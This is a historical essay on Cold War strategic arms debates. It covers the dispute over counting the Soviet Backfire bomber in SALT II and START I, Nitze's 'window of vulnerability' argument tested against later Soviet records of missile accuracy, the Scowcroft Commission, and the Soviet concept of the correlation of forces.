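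The phrase "equality and equal security" went into the preamble of SALT II, and American officials were comfortable with it because they read it differently from the Soviets. An options paper from about the beginning of 1976, now in the Ford Library, includes a draft public defence of the treaty they hoped to sign. The draft cites the phrase and lists the provisions that meet it, including equal ceilings and the exclusion of tactical nuclear weapons and allied forces. The Americans were thus ready to justify excluding their aircraft in Europe by the same principle that Soviet negotiators had used to demand that those aircraft be counted.

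### How far the Backfire could fly

An American satellite first photographed the Backfire in August 1969, at a factory in Kazan. The twin-engined bomber had wings that swung back for supersonic flight. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker 1980), a case study by a US Air Force colonel, puts its weight at about 270,000 pounds, more than twice that of the American FB-111 bomber and nearly two-thirds that of the B-1. The Soviet air force and navy both received it from 1974.

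Analysts estimated the Backfire's range by measuring the aircraft in satellite photographs, calculating how much fuel it could hold, and making assumptions about its engines and how it would fly. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* gives the results that American agencies reported in a joint intelligence estimate of December 1976, and the range that became known after the Cold War. The Soviet figure is a radius that Brezhnev's side gave Kissinger. A bomber's radius is roughly half its range, so the table doubles or halves each figure to make them comparable.

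| Estimate, without refuelling | Range, one way (km) | Radius, out and back (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government, January 1976 | 4,400–4,800 | 2,200–2,400 |
| CIA and State Department | 6,500–7,700 | 3,300–3,800 |
| US Air Force | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Known after the Cold War | 6,800 | 3,400 |

The higher estimates rested on the assumptions that fuel took up most of the available space, that the engines were improved versions of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that the aircraft took off and cruised as efficiently as possible. The CIA dropped these assumptions after it obtained new intelligence, which it has not fully declassified. Overestimating the fuel load seems to have caused a large part of the error. A defence magazine published technical data in 1975 that put the Backfire's fuel load at about 68 tonnes, while a fact sheet its designers released in 1992 put it at 54 tonnes.

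The CIA had the better estimate of the Backfire's range. The agencies disagreed over how much of the United States the bomber could reach, but its classification depended more on whether to count one-way missions. Both estimates exceeded 5,500 kilometres, the treaty's threshold for intercontinental missiles, so the Backfire would count as intercontinental on a one-way flight. If it had to return, even the Air Force estimate would put its reach below that distance.

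Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's second secretary of defense, did count them. The Heritage Foundation quotes his judgement that Backfires could cover nearly all of the United States on one-way flights if they landed in third countries. He thought that with refuelling and a stop at Arctic bases, they could cover about as much and still return to those bases. The bombers would have to fly high and slower than sound on these flights, since flying low to avoid radar uses much more fuel.

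Refuelling in flight was the easiest way to extend the Backfire's range. The aircraft had a refuelling probe, and in 1971 observers noted one refuelling from a tanker near Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)*. But the Soviet Union had few tankers; the SALT II documents list 31 converted Bisons. Croker reports that the American delegation left refuelling out of its first estimates because Washington wanted to keep its own tanker fleet, on which American bombers depended heavily, out of the talks.

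The agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions. The CIA and the State Department thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to assign Backfires to attack the United States, and expected it to improve the aircraft or build suitable tankers first. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army and the Air Force objected that Soviet leaders could use the bomber's range whenever they chose. Only the Air Force predicted that some Backfires would have targets in the United States.

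The location of the bombers' bases gives the CIA's view some support. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) counted 106 Backfires at air force bases and 102 at naval bases in July 1983. The naval aircraft were mainly for attacking ships. The others were based in places suited to attacks on Europe and Asia, though this does not rule out wartime plans for some of them to fly further.

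Each camp suspected the other of distorting the evidence. In 1976, newspapers reported accusations that the CIA had lowered its estimate to help the Ford administration get a treaty. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Space Review, later spoke to an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which had done the CIA's analysis. The engineer said that Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. This account is second-hand, but Sweetman's own calculation from a published photograph gave 50 tonnes of fuel, close to the CIA's estimate.

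### From Vladivostok to Vienna

The Soviet Union had some reason to think the question was settled. In 1973 Nitze, then on the American delegation, tried to have the Backfire discussed as a heavy bomber, and Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. Right after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 would count. Senator Jackson's office objected, the Pentagon wanted to try to have the Backfire counted, and in March 1975 the American draft treaty listed it as a heavy bomber. American officials conceded in the Ford Library paper that Moscow probably thought this contradicted what the leaders had agreed.

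The same paper sets out five ways of handling the aircraft:

- postpone the issue, along with cruise missiles, to later talks;
- leave the number of Backfires free but restrict their bases, tankers, armament and training;
- cap the number separately from the main ceiling;
- count every Backfire within the 2,400;
- exempt the Backfire in return for a freeze on Soviet heavy missiles.

The officials thought the fourth option would be the easiest to get through Congress. They expected critics to say that a separate cap of 300 raised the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,700, and that leaving the number uncapped made the equal ceilings a fraud.

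Kissinger tried to negotiate a separate cap on the Backfire in Moscow in January 1976. *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, sent that night, reports that he first asked what kind of flight the Soviet radius of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres assumed. A Soviet general only repeated the figure. Kissinger then proposed that the Soviet Union deploy no more than 275 Backfires up to the end of 1982, while the United States deployed cruise missiles on no more than 25 surface ships. He argued that the two weapons had similar ranges, since the missiles would fly up to 2,500 kilometres. This understated the Backfire's range, because a cruise missile flies one way, and by the Soviet figure a Backfire on a one-way mission could fly nearly twice as far as the missile.

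Brezhnev did not reject the offer outright, but he and Gromyko repeated that the Backfire was not strategic. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, "guaranteed" that the Politburo would never agree to count it, because its members had approved it as an aircraft for attacking neighbouring regions. In Washington, Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs also had growing reservations about the offer. The administration replaced it with a three-year arrangement that would have frozen Backfire production. The Soviet government angrily turned this down, preferring to work from the January proposal, and Ford gave up on a treaty in an election year.

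The Pentagon's position changed under Carter. Harold Brown told his staff and the Joint Chiefs that protecting American cruise missiles was far more important than counting the Backfire, which left only the Joint Chiefs insisting that it be counted. The administration now wanted written assurances. Gromyko offered a letter in September 1977, and the two sides spent much of the next two years negotiating its contents. In 1978 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, proposed telling the Soviet side that the United States would "count or counter" the bomber, by including it in the ceiling or by improving American air defences. Carter chose a cheaper way to counter it and reserved the right to build a comparable aircraft, though Jones didn't want one.

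Brezhnev gave Carter the statement in Vienna on 16 June 1979. In it, the Soviet Union described the Backfire as a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it intercontinental reach, either by increasing its radius of action enough to strike the United States or by refuelling it in flight. It also promised not to raise production above "the present rate". Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that this meant 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The two sides argued into the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the number and, in Croker's account, called it "another Soviet concession".

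### Thirty a year

The production promise was the easiest part of the statement to check because it was the only part with a number. American analysts went back through satellite photographs taken each summer and counted the Backfires they could find.

| Year to mid-July | Backfires built |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 31 |
| 1979 | 22 |
| 1980 | 30 |
| 1981 | 31 |
| 1982 | 31 |
| 1983 | 30 |

By this count, the "present rate" when Brezhnev spoke was 22 a year, probably because the factory was retooling for a new model. A ceiling of 30 therefore let production rise by more than a third from the previous year's figure. But 30 was close to what the factory had built the year before that, and the ceiling prevented a much larger increase, if the Soviet Union wanted one.

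In two of the four years after the promise, the analysts counted 31 Backfires, one over the limit. Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, had earlier questioned whether one or two extra aircraft a year would be grounds for abandoning it. The State Department answered in 1979 that the United States would abrogate the treaty if the Soviet Union broke the limit. It is hard to believe any administration would have given up limits on some 2,250 Soviet weapons over one medium bomber, and the excess may only have reflected when the analysts' year began and ended.

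The other promises were less clear. Carter said in Vienna that any significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement, and the Soviet side answered that his interpretation did not bind it. American critics also objected that Brezhnev had promised not to give the aircraft a capability that, by every American estimate, it already had. In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to make ratification conditional on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. The committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half. With the 131 Backfires built by then and about 75 FB-111s, the amendment would have added roughly 98 to the Soviet total and 38 to the American one. It was sensible to count aircraft with partial capability as fractions,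 but the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused.

### The sequel in START I

American negotiators tried again to count the Backfire in START I, and the Soviet Union again refused. The two sides settled on a Soviet declaration outside the treaty, which was public but not legally binding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* gives its terms. The Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental capability in any way, including by equipping it for refuelling in flight. It would have no more than 300 Backfires in the air force and 200 in the navy, and could not raise one limit by lowering the other.

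The Soviet Union had for the first time accepted a limit on the size of the Backfire force, but the limit required little sacrifice because total production came to just under 500 when it ended in the early 1990s. The separate naval figure had some value because it stopped the Soviet Union from transferring naval Backfires to the air force once the air force had 300.

### Whether it should have counted

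Critics argued that arms control should rest on what a weapon can do, because intentions can change overnight. The Joint Chiefs held this view throughout. A House Armed Services panel argued that promises about how the Soviet Union would use the Backfire in peacetime were irrelevant, since the danger was how it would use the aircraft in war. The panel estimated that 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 percent to the megatonnage the Soviet Union could deliver.

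Counting the Backfire would also have made SALT II much stricter. The Soviet Union had about 200 Backfires by the end of 1981, so it would have had to remove some 450 weapons by then instead of 254. For this reason, the critics thought the exemption was very valuable to Moscow, and State Department and arms control officials doubted that Moscow would ever give it up.

Defenders of the exemption answered that the extra bombers would hardly change a nuclear war. Soviet missiles could already destroy every important American target several times over, and Backfires would only "make the rubble bounce", a phrase Croker reports from the Pentagon. Bombers were also too slow for a surprise attack. The Backfire was the Soviet Union's best weapon of its kind against aircraft carriers or targets in Europe, and a one-way trip to America would have wasted it.

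The defenders also argued that if the United States counted a regional bomber because it could reach American territory under some conditions, Soviet negotiators would ask why American aircraft in Europe did not count, since they could reach Soviet territory under ordinary conditions. State Department officials thought the United States would lose far more than it gained from that discussion. The Heritage Foundation reports a widespread belief that Washington had exempted the Backfire precisely to get the Soviets to drop their demand to count those aircraft. Each exemption did help to protect the other, but the timing does not fit a straightforward trade, because Brezhnev had set the demand aside before the Americans put the Backfire in their draft.

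Neither government applied its own definition consistently. In 1969 the Soviets defined a weapon as strategic if it could hit the other side's homeland. A Backfire could do so on a one-way flight, so Soviet negotiators appealed to the bomber's mission instead. The Americans judged the Backfire by its range but defended their own aircraft in Europe on the grounds that their mission was to protect allies. The case for treating the Backfire as a regional bomber was stronger, given what is now known about its range and basing, provided the same reasoning also applied to the American aircraft.

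Brezhnev's assurances concerned only attacks on the United States. The Soviet Union could keep them and still use the Backfire to bomb Western Europe, which was within the bomber's ordinary range. Croker quotes a European complaint that "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans".

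## The window of vulnerability

In his case against SALT II, Nitze argued that by the early 1980s Soviet ICBMs alone could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos, so his case did not depend on the Backfire. He also argued that Soviet leaders would gain leverage from that ability even if they never fired. New American missiles would not arrive until the middle of the decade or later, and supporters of those missiles called the years in between the "window of vulnerability".

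### Nitze's scenario

Nitze first made the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, in an article that the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) reprints. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, follows its development over the next four years. In its full form the argument has four steps:

1. The Soviet Union will soon have enough accurate warheads to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs while firing only a fraction of its own.
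2. The United States will still have submarine missiles and bombers. But the missiles are too inaccurate to destroy silos and the bombers are too slow, so these weapons are useful mainly against cities.
3. A president will not order an attack on Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union will have kept enough missiles to destroy American cities in return.
4. Soviet leaders will know this and take bigger risks around the world. In the next serious crisis Washington will have to back down, as Moscow did over Cuba in 1962.

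Only the first step and part of the second are about how weapons would perform. The rest is about what leaders would decide, and for that Nitze relied on the claim that Soviet leaders did not find nuclear war unthinkable. His main evidence was civil defence. According to a Soviet manual, evacuation and shelters would hold civilian casualties to an estimated 3 or 4 percent of the population, even if the United States attacked cities directly. Nitze acknowledged that the manual might be too optimistic, but he thought it showed that Soviet leaders planned to survive.

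He wanted American forces strong enough that a Soviet first strike, followed by an American reply against Soviet weapons, would leave the result "sufficiently even and inconclusive" to be unattractive. Only an exchange measure could test whether a country met this standard. He did not ask for American superiority, which he thought was probably out of reach.

The article included two charts by T. K. Jones, Nitze's former assistant, which projected the ratio of Soviet to American throw-weight and showed an immense Soviet lead within a decade. Analysts called the throw-weight that each side would have left after a first attack its "residual potential". American intelligence estimates included measures of this kind from about 1976 until 1981.

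Such a measure depends heavily on the assumed attack, as a calculation with launchers shows. In the late 1970s, American analysts often assumed that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 percent of the 1,054 American ones. Before the attack, the Soviet Union leads by 1.3 to 1. Afterwards, it has 1,190 missiles to the Americans' 105, a lead of 11 to 1. If the same attack destroys only 43 percent of the American missiles, the Soviet lead is 2 to 1. Neither result includes submarines or bombers.

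### Team B and the accuracy estimates

In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write a rival estimate. The group, known as Team B, included Nitze, and the Harvard historian Richard Pipes wrote its main report. Team B warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Someone leaked the findings soon after Carter's election. Nitze and other former officials then gave similar warnings through the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group that campaigned for higher defence spending.

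Garthoff judges in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong. Team B predicted 500 Backfires by 1984, but there were 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines and treated the lack of evidence as ominous. It described a military build-up without economic limits just when Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending.

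The official analysts had their own reasons to fear complacency. Through most of the 1960s they had greatly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In 1966, for example, they expected it to have no more than 1,200 by 1976, about 400 fewer than it actually had by then.

Historians disagree about whether Team B caused the inflated estimates of Soviet accuracy. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, thinks it skewed the CIA's later figures (von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*). Garthoff attributes the change to new evidence from Soviet flight tests. The sequence of estimates supports Garthoff. Before Team B, analysts thought the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres at best, and afterwards they generally assumed about 400 metres. The larger change came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing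 improved versions of its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took these for a new generation of missiles that they had expected only in the early 1980s, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. By 1978 they expected a serious threat to Minuteman in 1980 or 1981, rather than between 1981 and 1985 as they had in 1974.

### The chance of destroying a silo

Those revisions mattered so much because of the way accuracy enters the calculation. The single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, is:

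Kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)^2)

The lethal radius is the greatest distance from which the explosion will destroy the silo. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, which follows from the definition of CEP. If it is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the silo survives one time in sixteen. If it is half the CEP, the silo survives 84 percent of the time.

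*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives the figures for an attack on Minuteman. A warhead of about half a megaton had a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres against a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Bunn and Tsipis used the American estimate of 250 metres for the CEP of the best Soviet missiles and assumed that 75 percent of those missiles would work. The table repeats their calculation, then redoes it with a CEP of 400 metres, about what the improved missiles achieved in Soviet tests.

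| | CEP of 250 m (American estimate) | CEP of 400 m (Soviet records) |
|---|---|---|
| (Lethal radius / CEP)^2 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| Silo destroyed by one working warhead | 63% | 32% |
| Silo destroyed by two working warheads | 86% | 54% |
| Silo destroyed by two warheads, each 75% reliable | 72% | 43% |
| Minuteman silos surviving, out of 1,000 | about 280 | about 570 |

The two-warhead figures assume that each warhead hits or misses independently. For working warheads at 250 metres, the chance that both fail to destroy the silo is 0.37 × 0.37, or 14 percent. Allowing for reliability reduces each warhead's chance of destroying the silo to 0.63 × 0.75, or 47 percent, and the two chances are then combined in the same way.

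An error of 150 metres in estimating the CEP therefore doubles the number of surviving silos. Minuteman silos held 2.1 warheads on average, so the United States would have about 1,200 ICBM warheads left instead of 590. Soviet figures for the improved missiles range from 350 to 430 metres, which would leave about 490 to 620 silos. For the earlier MIRVed missiles, which the Soviet Union was still deploying in 1978, the records give 650 to 700 metres, which would leave more than 800.

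### What the Soviet records show

The Soviet figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers, now at the Hoover Institution, contain copies of official documents and his own notes from the time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* to compare what American analysts believed about Soviet missiles with what Soviet planners recorded.

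| Soviet missiles | In service from | CEP in American estimates | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Last SS-18 model and SS-24 in silos | 1988 | | 220 m |

The Soviet Union did build missiles as accurate as American analysts had feared, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and began deploying them in 1988. By 1990 it had 114 in silos, carrying 1,140 warheads, which was too few to aim two at each Minuteman missile.

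Nitze was right about the number of Soviet warheads, but the estimate of what each one could do was wrong. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 278 of the improved SS-18s, whose 2,780 warheads were more than enough to aim two at every American ICBM silo.

In 1978 and 1979 American intelligence projected how many Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads on each. The 1978 estimate was that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 would survive such an attack. An estimate for 1981 put the expected damage at 75 to 80 percent, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig repeated the calculation with Soviet figures and found that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability American analysts had credited it with ten years earlier. His model reproduced the American results when he used the American assumptions about accuracy and yield, so the disagreement comes from the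 data, not the method.

Podvig's other assumptions were fairly generous to the attacker. He gave Soviet missiles 85 percent reliability, assumed that silos would fail at 1,500 pounds per square inch instead of 2,000, and ignored interference between warheads. The CEP figures probably also overstate the missiles' accuracy, because the Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a flight from a Soviet missile base to an American one was 8,000 to 9,000, and errors generally grow with distance. The figures are also uncertain because Soviet engineers recorded the maximum error, which Podvig had to divide by 2.3 to get the CEP.

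American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. In 1978 they thought about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. The records suggest that about 300 would have been available for retaliation in 1979. Some analysts estimated that the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and 41 percent could withstand 150 or less. Both errors increased the Soviet Union's calculated lead after an exchange.

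Podvig argues that Soviet planners were not trying to acquire a first-strike force. They spent heavily on silos, on electronics that could survive radiation, and on guidance systems that would let a missile launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on its silo. They also flight-tested a self-steering warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, but shelved it in 1980. This evidence about intentions is less conclusive than the evidence about accuracy, since a country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive. But a government that badly wanted to destroy silos would probably have kept the self-steering warhead.

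The records also weaken the last step of Nitze's argument. His scenario required Soviet leaders to believe they could destroy the Minuteman force, and their own test results gave them little reason to believe it.

### The objections at the time

Nitze's critics in the 1970s did not have these records. Most accepted the American accuracy figures, at least for the sake of argument, and attacked other parts of the scenario.

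Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, questioned whether warheads would explode where they needed to. In a paper for the Joint Committee's hearing in April 1976, he noted that a warhead aimed at a silo had to detonate within some hundreds of feet of it. A fuse that measured air pressure was not precise enough, and American forces could jam one that used radar. That left a fuse triggered by contact with the ground. Garwin proposed to defeat it by surrounding each silo with rows of thin steel rods, at a cost of about $60,000 for the steel. A warhead arriving at many times the speed of sound would break up on a rod before it could explode. He admitted that the attacker could use earlier explosions to clear the rods away. He was surprised that the Defense Department had shown little interest in cheap defences of this kind, given how often it warned that Minuteman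 was vulnerable.

Bunn and Tsipis concentrated on what a Soviet planner could not know before attacking. Nobody had ever fired hundreds of ICBMs at once, or exposed a real silo to a nuclear explosion. They started from the 72 percent in the table above and asked how much each uncertainty might reduce it.

| What goes wrong for the attacker | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| CEP 10 percent larger than in tests | 66% |
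| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Explosive effect 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent stronger than expected | 68% |
| Warheads interfere with one another | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

The interference, which specialists called fratricide, arises because the attacker must send two warheads to each silo. If they arrive together, radiation from the first explosion destroys the second warhead. If they arrive seconds apart, the second flies into a fireball and a column of debris. Lethal particles would take up to 20 minutes to fall, and the dust would erode a warhead entering it at six kilometres per second. The attacker would therefore have to wait at least several minutes, and American missiles that had survived the first wave could leave their silos in the meantime. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that fratricide and these launches would together reduce the damage to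 56 percent, although the attacker might prevent the launches by exploding more warheads over the missile fields at intervals.

They concluded that a planner could not be confident of destroying much more than half of the force. With the real Soviet accuracy, the result would have been about the same, 43 percent, without any of these misfortunes. But they expected this conclusion to stop holding, because missile accuracy had been doubling about every seven years. If the Soviet CEP fell by half, an attack would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos even if everything else went badly for the attacker.

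The United States could also launch its ICBMs before the attack arrived, since nearly 30 minutes would pass between detection of the Soviet missiles and the first explosions over the silos. Bunn and Tsipis wrote that Washington had renounced such a policy because a false alarm could start a war, but that no Soviet planner could rely on the renunciation. Officials disagreed about keeping the option. In 1979 William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to withdraw it. He argued that American warning systems were not good enough, and that the American missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty.

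The most familiar objection was that the United States also had submarines and bombers. Submarines at sea were out of reach, and the Soviet Union could not attack both bombers and silos without giving one of them warning. Only submarine missiles could reach the airfields before bombers on alert took off, and those missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. If the Soviet Union launched its submarine missiles and ICBMs at the same time, the submarine missiles would hit the airfields more than 15 minutes before the first ICBMs reached the silos, and a president would very likely launch the American ICBMs in that time.

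Nitze accepted that many of these weapons would survive. In a letter to Senator Frank Church in September 1979, he estimated that a Soviet attack would destroy 90 percent of American ICBMs, 35 percent of submarine missiles and half of the bombers. The attack would use about 35 percent of Soviet ICBM warheads, under 20 percent of Soviet submarine missiles and no bombers. He asked what a president could sensibly do with the remaining American weapons. Firing them at cities would kill tens of millions of Soviet civilians and provoke retaliation on the same scale against the United States.

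This is the strongest part of Nitze's case, because a threat to commit suicide is not very credible. But it assumes that the president would see the Soviet attack as limited. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that more than 2,000 explosions near the ground would kill or injure between 20 and 40 million American civilians. Defense Secretary Schlesinger had testified in 1974 that an attack with one warhead on each silo might kill 800,000 people, but later official estimates for a militarily effective attack ran from 3.5 to 22 million. It is hard to imagine Soviet leaders counting on restraint from a president who had just lost millions of citizens.

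Nitze replied that the Soviet population would be much better protected. He told Carter's advisers in 1976 that by the mid-1980s an American retaliation might kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet people, or roughly 12 million. A later CIA study estimated 85 million immediate deaths if the Soviet Union made little or no preparation, 60 million if people filled the urban shelters, and 15 million if it also evacuated the cities completely. Nitze's figure was thus plausible only with a nearly perfect evacuation, which would have taken time and given the United States a reason to send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert.

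Some officials found the comparison of casualties meaningless. Harold Brown reported to Carter in 1977 that Nitze saw a real difference between a war that killed 70 million Americans and 100 million Soviets and a war with those numbers reversed. Brown disagreed, partly because the estimates were too uncertain to tell the two outcomes apart. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that a lead in surviving missiles brought political gains only if both sides kept sparing cities until one of them gave in. Nitze answered that Jervis was assuming Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and pointed to the invasion of Afghanistan as the kind of risk-taking that nuclear confidence encouraged.

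Afghanistan is weak evidence for this. *The Nitze Scenario* says the most convincing explanation today is that Brezhnev feared a pro-American government on the Soviet border. Also, only 60 improved SS-18s were in service when the Soviets invaded in December 1979. Still, Nitze was not alone in thinking that the nuclear balance affected crises. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that Kissinger dismissed superiority as meaningless in 1974, but by 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that the prospect of Soviet superiority was worrying. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, took a middle position in 1978, calling Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" but Minuteman's growing exposure "unpleasantly real".

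### SALT II and the MX

Nitze judged SALT II by what forces would remain after a Soviet attack, but the treaty did not try to regulate that. He wrote to Carter in March 1977 that cutting the number of launchers would make nuclear war more likely unless the Soviet Union also gave up much of its throw-weight. SALT II did not require this, so it failed Nitze's standard.

The treaty could not have closed the window of vulnerability, because its ceilings allowed the Soviet Union roughly 6,150 warheads on its existing MIRVed ICBM types, and an attacker needed only about 2,100 to aim two at every American silo. A treaty would have had to cut the allowed number by about two-thirds or limit missile accuracy, and neither government knew how to verify a limit on accuracy. The treaty did not create the vulnerability, though, since without it the Soviet Union could have had even more warheads.

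In June 1979 Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, asked Nitze whether the limit of ten warheads on each SS-18 wasn't useful. Nitze thought not, because he did not expect the Soviet Union to load that many before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. But the improved SS-18 entered service with ten warheads in 1979. Kataev's papers show that Soviet designers had considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with 18. Podvig counts their cancellation as a success for SALT II, though he adds that the Soviet side may simply have found them impractical.

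The limit mattered a great deal to Nitze's own remedy. In his 1976 article he proposed building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so an attacker would have to strike every shelter. The Pentagon developed such a plan for the MX, with 200 missiles, 5,000 shelters and 8,000 miles of special roads in Nevada and Utah. Hitting each shelter once would have taken 5,000 warheads, most of the 6,150 that SALT II allowed on existing Soviet types. With 38 warheads on each of its 308 SS-18s, the Soviet Union would have had 11,704 on that missile alone, enough to hit every shelter twice. The shelters therefore made sense only if Soviet warheads were limited, and the only limit on offer was in SALT II, which Nitze opposed.

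Nevada and Utah rejected the plan, which left the United States with nowhere to put the missile except in silos, even though the missile had been designed to escape the threat to them.

### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a bipartisan commission to recommend a way of basing the MX missile. Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and Ford's former national security adviser, led it, and its senior counsellors included Brown, Kissinger, Schlesinger and Rumsfeld. The commission reported in April, and Reagan endorsed its advice to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

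The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 US silos with only part of its ICBM force. But it assessed ICBMs together with submarines and bombers, which presented an attacker with different problems. It also rejected the idea that one calculation could settle whether the United States was secure, describing deterrence as "not an abstract notion amenable to simple quantification".

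This changed the purpose of the MX. Its supporters had wanted a missile that could survive a first strike and then attack Soviet silos. The commission wanted it mainly for the second task, arguing that it would be dangerous if the Soviet Union could destroy American silos and command bunkers but the United States could not destroy Soviet ones. For survivability, the commission favored a small mobile missile with a single warhead, an idea relevant to the later START II negotiations.

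Critics saw the reversal as an admission of fraud. The Christian magazine Sojourners listed the window of vulnerability with the missile gap of 1960 among the "great nuclear hoaxes". *The Politics of Saving the MX*, in The New Leader, called the findings merely a recipe for acquiring the missile. The charge of fraud goes too far, since the commission was relying on accuracy estimates that the intelligence agencies still held. But its solution did make the targets more tempting. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 77 of the 100 MX missiles, carrying 770 warheads, whereas an attack on Minuteman would use more warheads than it destroyed. They probably overstated the immediate danger, because they assumed that the Soviet Union had 100 missiles with single very large warheads, and Podvig's table of deployed missiles lists only 30.

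In early 1984 the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, and their next major estimate postponed the date of Minuteman's vulnerability by ten years, to the early 1990s. In 1985 they raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the figure in the Soviet records. By then the MX was nearly ready, and the United States eventually put 50 of the missiles in Minuteman silos. It also kept the option of launching its ICBMs under attack, which von Hippel considers the most dangerous legacy of the episode because it leaves a president only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

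American accuracy improved faster than Soviet accuracy, and von Hippel argues that the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II created a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos between 1986 and 1990. He describes Soviet mobile missiles as a response. The Soviet Union had already begun developing the SS-25, its road-mobile ICBM, in 1977, so its planners seem to have worried about their silos while Nitze was worrying about Minuteman.

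## The Soviet correlation of forces

Nitze's scenario depended on how Soviet leaders would judge the balance. They used the term "correlation of forces" (*sootnosheniye sil*) for the overall balance between two opposing sides, of which military strength was only one part. Soviet military staffs also calculated a narrower, numerical version called the "correlation of forces and means".

### What went into the judgement

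Deane (1976), in *The Soviet Concept of the "Correlation of Forces"*, surveyed Soviet speeches and journals for the Pentagon's research agency. Richard Pipes, who wrote Team B's main report later that year, supervised the work. The most detailed definition Deane found was in a 1974 article by Georgy Shakhnazarov in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. It lists four groups of factors:

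- economic: output per head, productivity, growth, the skills of the workforce and the state of science;
- military: the quantity and quality of weapons, morale, training, organization and doctrine;
- political: how broad a government's social base is, how quickly it can decide, and how far people support its policies;
- international movements: their size, influence and unity.

Shakhnazarov thought an analyst could use this list to judge one region or one moment, and to make short-term forecasts. He considered the world balance "incomparably more complex", because some factors changed in importance or behaved unpredictably. It also included "wandering" values, forces that had not taken a side. Deane suggests Egypt as an example, along with North Vietnam, which had not taken a side in the Soviet quarrel with China. Deane concludes that Soviet leaders judged the world balance largely by intuition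 and regional balances more systematically.

Soviet translators avoided using "balance of power" for "correlation of forces". Soviet writers objected that a balance of power compares states instead of classes, favours the status quo and puts too much weight on arms. They expected the correlation of forces to keep shifting towards socialism.

### Turning points and parity

Soviet writers named three great shifts in the correlation of forces, all in their own favour. The first was the revolution of 1917. Deane's summary dates the second to 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, but his main text dates it to the end of the Second World War, when Germany's defeat made room for other socialist states. The third came in 1969–70, when, by Soviet accounts, the Soviet Union reached strategic parity with the United States.

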